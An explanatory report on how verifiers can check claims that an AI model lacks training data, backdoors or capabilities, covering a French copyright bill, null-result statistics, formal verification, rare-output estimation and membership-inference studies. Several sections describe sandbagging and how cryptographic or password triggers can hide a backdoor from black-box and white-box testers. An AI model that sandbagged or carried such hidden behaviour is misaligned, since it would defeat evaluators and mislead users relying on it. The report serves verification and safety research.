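# Verifying absences in AI systems: untrained data, missing backdoors, hidden capabilities and unlearning

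## Four claims of absence and what would count as evidence

An absence claim about an AI system is a statement that a model lacks particular training data, a behaviour or a capability. Developers make such claims to customers, courts and regulators. The prover, usually the developer, asserts the absence, and the verifier, who need not trust the prover, checks it. Much of the difficulty arises because the prover built the model and the verifier often sees only the finished product.

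That product is mostly a file of numbers. A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that during training, the network processes a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights until it handles them correctly. The final weights, often billions of them, include no list of those examples. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and changes the same weights.

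### Four situations

A bill before the French parliament could require AI developers to prove in court that they did not train on a protected work. Rights holders cannot tell whether their works were used, because developers keep their training data opaque. Maurel's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026) names this as a problem the bill should address. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a civil court would presume that an AI provider used a protected work if one clue from the system's development, deployment or output made the use plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to examine it on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a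 pas pu être examinée* (2026).

Suppose a lender downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and uses it to sort loan applications into "approve" and "deny". The lender wants to know that the model has no backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger could make a small change to an application and get it approved every time. The lender has all the weights and can run as many trial applications as it likes, but it does not know what to look for.

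Governments that test models for dangerous abilities face a different problem, because a model can fail a test of something it can do. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). If a model fails most of the exercises in such a test, it may be unable to do them, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates frontier models, describes an exercise in telling whether a model is failing deliberately.

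The last situation is a deletion request. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with OkCupid in March 2026. On 7 April Clarifai certified to the commission that it had deleted the photos, and on 16 April it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Both assurances came from Clarifai, and it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere, through licensing or in derived models. A company that wanted to keep its models would have to attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer carries the influence of certain data or no longer has a certain capability.

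### History, behaviour and capability

These claims differ in what would make them true, and evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

Training computes w = Train(D, r), where D is the training set, r is the randomness used in training and w is the resulting weights. The copyright claim is that a work d does not belong to D. This is a claim about the model's history, so nothing the model does later can change whether it is true. The parties have to agree on what counts as d, since a novel can enter a training set as a pirated copy, a translation or a string of long quotations in reviews.

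The lender needs a claim that the model's output f_w(x) is acceptable for every input x. A single bad input refutes this claim, but passing a thousand trials does not establish it, though we can mathematically bound what a given number of trials rules out.

A claim that a model lacks a capability ranges over elicitation methods instead of inputs. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's full ability, by prompting, training or other means. The claim is that the model scores below a threshold τ for every elicitation method e within a budget B. The budget is needed because enough fine-tuning might teach the model the skill it was supposed to lack. "This model cannot write working exploits" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated limit on how hard testers or attackers may try.

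A claim of deletion can be any of these. "We ran the deletion procedure" is a claim about history, "the model no longer recognises this face" is about behaviour, and "nobody can easily restore the recognition" is about capability. A company could truthfully make the first claim even if the other two were false.

Disputes easily shift from one kind of claim to another. A chatbot's failure to recite a novel shows how it behaves on the prompts somebody tried, but the developer may still have trained it on the novel, because training on a text does not always produce a model that recites it. Resemblance between a work and a model's output is also unreliable evidence that the model was trained on the work. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer writing in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), objects that works of one genre or period nearly always resemble each other, so such a likeness could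 trigger the French presumption almost at will. A clean training record gives the lender little evidence about a model's behaviour unless somebody has also established that clean data cannot produce the behaviour the lender is concerned about.

### What the verifier can see

With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the verifier can also read the model's weights and internal activations, the values that the neurons take while the model processes an input. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between the two, with a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Its definition of white-box access is broader than many, as it includes the ability to fine-tune the model. This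 matters because a verifier who may read the weights but not train them cannot run any test that depends on further training.

The taxonomy also separates access to the model from information about it, such as its training data, its developer's internal test results and its safeguards. For a history claim, this information may matter far more than access to the model. The lender in the example has complete white-box access but may know nothing about D. A novelist suing over a chatbot typically starts with black-box access and no inside information.

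Time is the other thing that evaluators run short of. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days, and they note that two outside evaluators, one of them the AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. To fill the gap they propose three levels:

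| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive |

Developers have reasons to resist higher levels of access. An evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from next-word probabilities alone, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that technical safeguards, confidentiality agreements and supervised access can handle most of these risks. They argue that wider access reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that exists. These errors matter most to anyone relying on an absence claim.

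### What a null result is worth

When a test finds nothing, how much that null result should reassure us depends on how often the test would have found the thing if it had been there.

Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that they keep until the data make it hard to believe. Tests on AI models commonly take absence as the default, such as assuming that the developer did not train on a particular book or that the model has no backdoor. In a backdoor test, for example, the false positive rate is how often the test reports a backdoor when there is none, and the power is how often it reports a backdoor when there is one. Testers tend to fix a low false positive rate first and accept whatever power results. This is a sensible way to protect a developer against false accusation, but it does much less for a verifier who wants to be sure of absence, because failing to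 reject the default does not confirm it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows the size of the gap. Let π be the probability of presence before the test, α the false positive rate and p the power. A null result has probability 1 − p if the thing is present and 1 − α if it is absent, so:

P(present | null) = π(1 − p) / [π(1 − p) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

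The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the odds are even beforehand (π = 50%) and the false positive rate is 1%.

| Power | Probability of presence after a null result | Probability of presence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% |

In the top row, a positive result raises the probability of presence from 50% to 83%, but a null result lowers it by only one percentage point. The test is therefore useful to a claimant but almost useless to a developer. A developer that announces "an audit with a 1% false positive rate found nothing" has quoted the wrong number, because the verifier needs to know the test's power.

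The starting probability matters too. A verifier who had good reason for suspicion and began at 90% would still put the probability of presence at 31% after a null result from the test with 95% power. A verifier who began at 10% would put it below 1% after the same result.

Repeating a weak test can sometimes help. Twenty independent null results from the test with 5% power would lower the probability of a backdoor from 50% to about 30%, though a clean model would have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm over those twenty rounds. This calculation depends on the rounds being independent. If they all use the same kind of prompt and the trigger never occurs in prompts of that kind, the later rounds add no evidence.

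A test's power depends on what it has to detect. Power differs between a book that the developer repeated a hundred times in the training data and one that appeared once, and between a clumsy backdoor and one whose maker had studied the test. Researchers can measure power only where they know the truth, usually because they planted the book or backdoor themselves. The resulting figure applies to a real case only to the extent that the case resembles the planted one, and a dishonest prover will try to make the two differ.

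### Three routes to assurance

A verifier can also assume presence until the prover shows otherwise. The French bill does roughly this once a claimant has produced a clue. Rudoni calls this an impossible negative proof, because the provider must show that it did not use a given work, the bill does not indicate how, and the model has billions of parameters. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale contains a similar complaint, that the presumption would be rebuttable only in theory.

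The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the French state on draft laws, took a calmer view. It observed that only the provider knows how it built the system, and that the provider could ask the court to appoint an expert, with trade secrets protected. It also stressed that the bill presumes use, not infringement, so a provider that failed to disprove use could still argue that the law permitted it. Rudoni replies that if an expert can settle the matter, the claimant could request one and no presumption is needed.

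Rudoni's objection is strong if the weights are the only evidence, but much weaker if the provider kept records. Showing that a work is missing from a complete, finite list takes little more than a search, with some care over copies and excerpts. The hard part is convincing a distrustful verifier that the list is complete and that training on it alone produced these weights. "Impossible" therefore overstates the problem, at least for developers that prepared to answer the question before training.

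The first route to assurance is to test the finished model, which requires the least from the prover. Tests include searches for backdoor triggers, attempts to draw out hidden capabilities, and membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. How strongly a null result supports a claim of absence depends on the test's power, the probability that it would detect the thing if it were present.

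The second is to record how the developer made the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* introduces the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. These protocols use a training transcript, a record of the data, code, randomness and intermediate versions of the model that somebody can check later. Commitments, short cryptographic fingerprints that fix data or weights without revealing them, can stop the trainer from secretly swapping the data afterwards. Developers have to do this work early, so they need a reason to do it. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes one, a presumption that a provider used protected works if it has not fully met its transparency duties. The Parliament thinks those duties should include an itemised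 list of the protected works in the training data.

The third route is to change the model so that the thing would be gone if it had been there. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a computer scientist who has studied hidden backdoors, compares this to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not the user's hands were dirty. The lender might fine-tune its downloaded model in a way that tends to destroy backdoors, without searching for one. If the treatment succeeds with probability q, the probability of presence falls from π to π(1 − q), and the verifier now needs evidence about q rather than about power. That evidence has the same weakness, because researchers measure q on faults they planted themselves. The treatment may also damage abilities the user wants to keep, and it doesn't show whether the supplier had planted anything, which a lender would presumably like to know before downloading the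 supplier's next model. Nor can it support a claim about history, since a developer that removes every trace of a novel from its weights has still trained on the novel.

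## What testing and formal verification can rule out

Suppose the lender runs a thousand random trial applications through its downloaded model and finds no faulty decisions. It can then calculate how often the model could still make faulty ones.

Let ε be the fraction of test inputs on which the model misbehaves. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. To exclude a fault of this frequency with confidence 1 − η, the tester needs that probability to be at most η. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, gives:

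m ≈ ln(1/η) / ε

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε tests. Equivalently, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The lender's thousand clean trials therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Ruling out a fault that affects one input in a million would take about three million clean trials for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%. In a service that handles a hundred million requests a day, that fault would occur about a hundred times a day.

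The rule assumes the tester recognises every failure. If the tester recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes the tests are independent draws from the mix of inputs the model will receive in use, which is hard to arrange before release.

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same chatbot can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models that had undergone safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. An automated judge graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000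 harmless answers, it would flag about 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the 74%.

### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

The rule of three applies only to inputs like the tested ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out what happens when the inputs in use differ from those in testing. One of its examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

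Triggers, here meaning any inputs that set off the bad behaviour, make up a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones. The model's average loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1, is ℓ₁ on triggers and ℓ₀ on everything else, and L is the gap between the two. The evaluator wants to estimate the risk in use:

R = δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀

A passive evaluator draws m random inputs from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that has a trigger, and proves that any method of estimating R has an expected error, on at least one of the two, of at least:

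(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The two models behave identically unless a test hits a trigger, and the probability that no test does is (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the evaluator has the same evidence about both models and must give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by δL. Suppose that triggers make up one test input in a million but a tenth of real inputs, and that L = 1. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.1, and the bound is about 0.023 after 100,000 tests. It falls to about 0.001 after three million tests, the number given by the rule of three.

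This result assumes that the triggered model gives no hint of its fault on other inputs and that the evaluator has no sample of real use. Srivastava constructs a worst case and does not claim that ordinary models behave this way.

An adaptive evaluator can choose each test in the light of earlier results, and may use any input at all. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava picks the triggers with a random hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below ε. Every new query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chose it. The lower bound on the error becomes:

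(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. The hash scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing. With the numbers above, the theorem shows only that the evaluator may be wrong by about two parts in ten million. An error that small matters if a single failure would be catastrophic, but it probably doesn't matter to the lender.

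For triggers to be rare in even a clever tester's inputs but constant in use, someone must hold a secret that the tester lacks. Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, u and v, and the model misbehaves when f(v) = u. A random pair of n-bit strings matches with probability 2^−n. Someone with the trapdoor can find a matching v for any u, and so can make every input in use a trigger, giving δ = 1. A tester with realistic computing power and no trapdoor has a negligible chance of distinguishing this model from a safe one.

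The proof assumes that the tester cannot compute f, even in the forward direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any v, compute u = f(v) and submit the pair. This assumption may fail for a verifier who has the weights, since the model must contain f in some form. If the verifier has only black-box access, the cryptography is hardly needed, because a backdoor triggered by a long secret password in the prompt would be just as hard to find, and no feasible number of trials could rule it out. Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights requires more elaborate cryptography.

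Srivastava's last theorem gives the evaluator white-box access and a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger condition is active. The probe's quality γ is its power minus its false positive rate, so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a coin toss has γ = 0. To estimate R to within t, with a probability of at most η of missing that target, the theorem asks for this many inputs from real use and as many again from testing:

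(18 / γ²t²) · ln(12/η)

An accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 1.2 million inputs of each kind when γ = 0.9 and 11 million when γ = 0.3. The number of inputs scales with 1/γ² because the probe's mistakes multiply the signal by γ, while noise falls only with the square root of the sample size.

The formula no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in testing, mainly because the evaluator now has inputs from real use. Averaging the model's loss on about 18,400 of these inputs gives the same accuracy without a probe, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses.

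The proof also contains an error, because its correction for the probe's mistakes ignores how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose the probe has 90% power and a 10% false positive rate, a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, and the loss is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. As the sample grows, the formula's risk estimate approaches about 0.012, but the true risk is 0.1. The method for estimating how often the trigger occurs is sound, and the number of samples it needs does grow as 1/γ². But the evaluator must know γ, and as with any test's power, researchers can measure γ only on triggers they already know about.

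### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification on every input, so it doesn't rely on sampling. Some writers argue that this is impossible for AI, usually citing Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

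Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever halts. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every model whether it is safe. For any program, one can build a model that runs the program and gives a dangerous reply if it finishes. If silence counts as safe, this model is safe exactly when the program never halts, so a universal safety checker could also decide whether any program halts.

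*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes from this and related theorems that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites similar results to argue that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable.

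Rice's theorem is about all programs, with no limit on their time or memory. The lender has one file of weights, which accepts inputs of limited size and performs a fixed number of operations on each. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI but also points out this exception. If the input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

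Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case. He replies to Melo and colleagues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee covering whatever it may become, and that no algorithm can provide one in general. This objection is weak against a claim about one released set of weights, because changing the weights makes a new model that needs a new certificate, but it is stronger against an agent that rewrites itself while running.

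Even when the weights stay fixed, verification can become undecidable again if an agent runs in a loop, feeding a model's output back in as input, perhaps indefinitely. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verifying a repeatedly applied network gets harder as the limit on running time rises. The problem starts in the class NP, where proposed solutions are quick to check, then becomes exponentially harder. With no limit, a search will eventually confirm a "yes" but may never confirm a "no". Longer tests do not solve this. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that, for a class of agents that accept inputs of any length, no algorithm can compute a test length at which agreement between two agents guarantees that they will always agree. A developer can restore decidability by capping the number of steps, as Melo and colleagues recommend.

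How hard it is to verify a single pass through a network depends on the network's design. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods handle easily. But n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

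Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention head reads exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether two of these transformers agree on every input is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of their description. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for more realistic transformers if their numerical precision has no upper limit. Deployed models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the undecidability result does not apply to them directly.

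These are all worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and a developer might make a model that is easy to verify. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that later safety training cannot guarantee such a model, because somebody could build one with a cryptographic backdoor that survives any efficient training that preserves its capabilities. The paper mainly relies on the claim that training cannot learn the backdoor's secret key. That seems insufficient on its own, since a treatment might destroy a backdoor without learning its key, as in Zamir's comparison with hand sanitizer.

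### What certificates cover today

Verification tools work on feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, and their developers compare them at an annual competition. The tools typically certify one small region of input space at a time. Suppose the lender's model were a small feed-forward network. The lender could take one application that the model should deny, let the stated income and loan size vary by up to 1%, and use a tool to check whether the model would approve any combination in that range.

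A simple method pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and a ReLU neuron turns that into a range from 0 to 2. The tool repeats this layer by layer until it has ranges for the final scores. If the lowest possible "deny" score exceeds the highest possible "approve" score, the network denies every input in the region, including combinations that nobody tried. The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores that neurons share inputs, so tools split the region and try again. Failing to obtain a certificate does not show that a bad input exists.

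Such a certificate rules out every backdoor that a 1% change to those two numbers could trigger for that one applicant. It does not cover other applicants or triggers in other fields. Dividing each of 20 fields into 100 ranges would give 10^40 regions to certify. Language models are harder still, and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* describes transformers as largely beyond current tools.

Melo and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the property by construction. A filter checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system can never emit a rejected output. This works only if somebody can write a rule for what to reject. A lender can easily write a rule that blocks loans above a legal maximum, but not one that picks out approvals caused by a backdoor, because they look like any other approval.

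### Estimating very rare outputs

A verifier who cannot prove that a bad output never occurs might still estimate its probability without waiting for it to appear. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random prompts and chose up to 256 target tokens for each. Each target was the model's top choice on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion prompts, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

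One family of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from an altered distribution q, under which the target is more common than under the original distribution p. It weights each hit by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the alteration. The other family, activation extrapolation, does not require any hits. Its main method records the model's activations on ordinary prompts, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts, so n prompts yield n² artificial examples. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

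Importance sampling did better. On the four-layer model, Wu and Hilton's reported errors imply that the best method was typically off by a factor of about five, while the best constant guess was off by a factor of about 14. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have those probabilities.

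Parulekar and Liu reran the comparison without the rescaling. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no hits and estimated the probability as zero, which a verifier could mistake for a clean result. The recombination method tended to overestimate instead. Their own method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten events. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to another. They found that the recombination method is preferable when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, because it tends to overestimate.

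Importance sampling also has a limit in principle, because it must find inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A secret trigger poses the same kind of search problem, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for inputs.

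Angell and colleagues estimate a different probability: the chance that one fixed request draws a harmful reply. They sample from a version of the model whose activations they have shifted towards harmful answers, then reweight the results. The method needs white-box access. It matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording offers little assurance about another.

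*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of faults, such as runaway response length, in models that can be reached only through an interface. The method generates prompts from a separate open model and moves step by step towards those that cause worse behaviour. The paper applies it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities apply only to this artificial prompt distribution and, as the paper stresses, do not estimate how often the faults occur in real use.

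The most accurate results so far come from much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates from the weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. In feed-forward networks with random weights, the method estimated the probability of events that occur on about two in a million inputs with a relative error below 30%. With the same computing budget, sampling could have tested only about 5,700 inputs, which would almost never include such an event. The method does not yet work on trained networks or on networks designed by an adversary. Wu and colleagues expect both cases to require information about how the weights were trained or chosen, which a verifier with only the finished model does not have.

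## Membership inference: looking for traces of particular data

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a chatbot on her book can usually examine only the model's present behaviour. Membership inference tries to work out from that behaviour whether particular text was in the training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the training text, so if the model predicts her chapters unusually well, the developer may have trained on them.

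### From a loss to a verdict

To score a text, a tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. Most tests need at least grey-box access because they use these probabilities.

The simplest test classifies a text as training data if its loss falls below a fixed threshold. This can produce false positives on text that is easy to predict. A page of multiplication tables, for example, has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. Several methods correct for difficulty. Zlib divides the model's loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model found least likely.

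A more thorough correction compares the suspect model with reference models whose training data the tester knows. For a text x, the full version has four steps:

1. Train many reference models, some with x in their training data and some without it.
2. Record each model's loss on x, and fit one distribution to each group.
3. Measure the suspect model's loss ℓ, and compute the likelihood ratio Λ = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x).
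4. Report x as a member of the training data if Λ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that few models trained without x would exceed it.

Suppose x is one of the novelist's chapters. In this invented example, models trained without the chapter have an average loss of 3.00 on it, models trained with it average 2.90, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The suspect model's loss is 2.85. That loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the developer used the chapter as if they didn't, which would raise a 50% prior probability to 73%. But about 7% of models trained without the chapter would have a loss at least that low. To hold the false positive rate to 1%, the tester would have to flag only losses below 2.77, which would catch only 9% of models trained with the chapter.

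Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots power (also called the true positive rate) against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Power at a low false positive rate is more useful. The test in this example has an AUC of 0.76, but it misses 91% of members at a threshold strict enough to support an accusation.

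### Why the trace is faint

Developers typically train large language models in a single pass over trillions of tokens, and many remove duplicates first. A novel of 130,000 tokens would be about one part in 15 million of a two-trillion-token corpus. *LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, cites an earlier theorem showing that, in a simplified setting, the success of any membership test approaches chance as the training set grows.

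Members and non-members also overlap. A news report that the developer never collected may share whole paragraphs with reports it did collect. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for these tests and accepted a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. No candidate met this limit in two of their sources, scientific papers from arXiv and a collection of mathematical code and proofs.

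### High scores from old articles

Early results looked better than this. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are older Wikipedia articles and the non-members are articles written after the models' training data was collected. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. Maini and colleagues then ran Min-K% on Wikipedia articles split at random between training and validation, and the AUC fell to about 0.5.

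They also replaced WikiMIA's members with older articles from the validation set, which the models had never trained on. Min-K% still separated these from the recent articles with an AUC of 0.7, although neither group contained any members. It was detecting the articles' age through changes in subject and style. Other researchers have beaten the best published scores on several such benchmarks with classifiers that don't use the model.

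### Two controlled studies of OLMo 2

Two studies from October 2026 avoid this mistake by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data. OLMo-Detect covers nine kinds of text and models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and where possible on quality and date. To check the match, they trained a classifier on the words alone, and it could not tell the two groups apart.

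They then ran 18 membership tests. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by both Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, and a method that learns from labelled examples. The more effective methods averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems but 0.59 on other kinds of text. Repetition in the training data does not explain the gap, since some of the most detectable problems appeared only once or twice.

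Shi and colleagues also made mismatched versions of seven of the nine groups, which changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. With mismatched mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for a plain loss test and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. A poor comparison group can therefore make a test miss real members as well as flag false ones.

In the second study, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into a real training run. They then repeated the final 50 billion tokens of base training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. The Allen Institute's own run otherwise used the same data in the same order, so its model served as an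 almost ideal reference model.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose documents were absent from the earlier training data. A single insertion raised the typical probability of a document's tokens by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Training therefore clearly leaves a trace, but documents vary so much that it rarely identifies any one of them. Even with the ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767 and the power was 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at this threshold would be false alarms.

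Refinements help with some texts. Dividing each document's score by its estimated noise raised the power to 8.8%, and adding a separate threshold for each kind of text raised it to 31.4%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were much easier to detect than arXiv papers, for which the highest power was 12.5%. Without a reference model, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.57 or a power of 1.6%.

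That is well below the 0.68 of OLMo-Detect, and several differences could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues did not match their groups on difficulty, so some of their signal may come from members that were easier to predict. Their average also includes the mathematics problems and larger models, which they found easier to test. For an ordinary long document that a developer used once, the lower figures are probably the better guide, though they come from one small model.

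### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests cannot give convincing evidence against a production model, however good they become. An accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would flag few models trained without the text in question. To measure this rate, the accuser would need to train such models repeatedly, using the developer's method and the rest of its data. The accuser has neither, and the training would be too expensive even with both.

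To estimate how often a test gives false alarms, testers usually run the suspect model on other texts that it cannot have been trained on, rather than running other models on the text in question, x, and count how many the test flags. Zhang and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show how this can fail. Suppose that models trained without x have a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal chance, but always have a loss of 1 on every other absent text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would produce no false alarms on the other texts, but would wrongly flag x for half of the models trained without it.

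The substitute texts also have to resemble x. Texts written after the model's cutoff date, when its developer stopped collecting data, have the same problem as WikiMIA. Some researchers instead compare arXiv papers from the month before the cutoff with papers from the month after. The two sets look alike, but the developer may have copied arXiv a year earlier. In that case none of the tested papers are members, and the test finds nothing even though the developer used thousands of older papers.

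The objection is weaker for models with a published training recipe. Banaei and colleagues tried a second reference model, which the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and it kept 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over chance. An accuser with enough money could train a similar model, but would need to reproduce the data mixture. For a closed model, only the developer could do that, and a developer able to repeat its training run without the novel must have records that would settle the question more directly.

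Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from canaries, which are random records planted before publication, and from long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

### What a failed test is worth

A developer accused of training on the novel might run a membership test on it and report that the test found nothing. This result has the same problem, because nobody outside the company can measure the test's power on this novel either.

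Banaei and colleagues' results show how far the answer depends on facts the verifier does not know. They inserted some arXiv papers several times. The table gives the power they measured at a 1% false positive rate and the probability of presence after a null result, starting from even odds.

| Copies in the training data | Power | Probability of presence after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 49% |
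| 2 | 14% | 46% |
| 4 | 41% | 37% |
| 8 | 79% | 18% |

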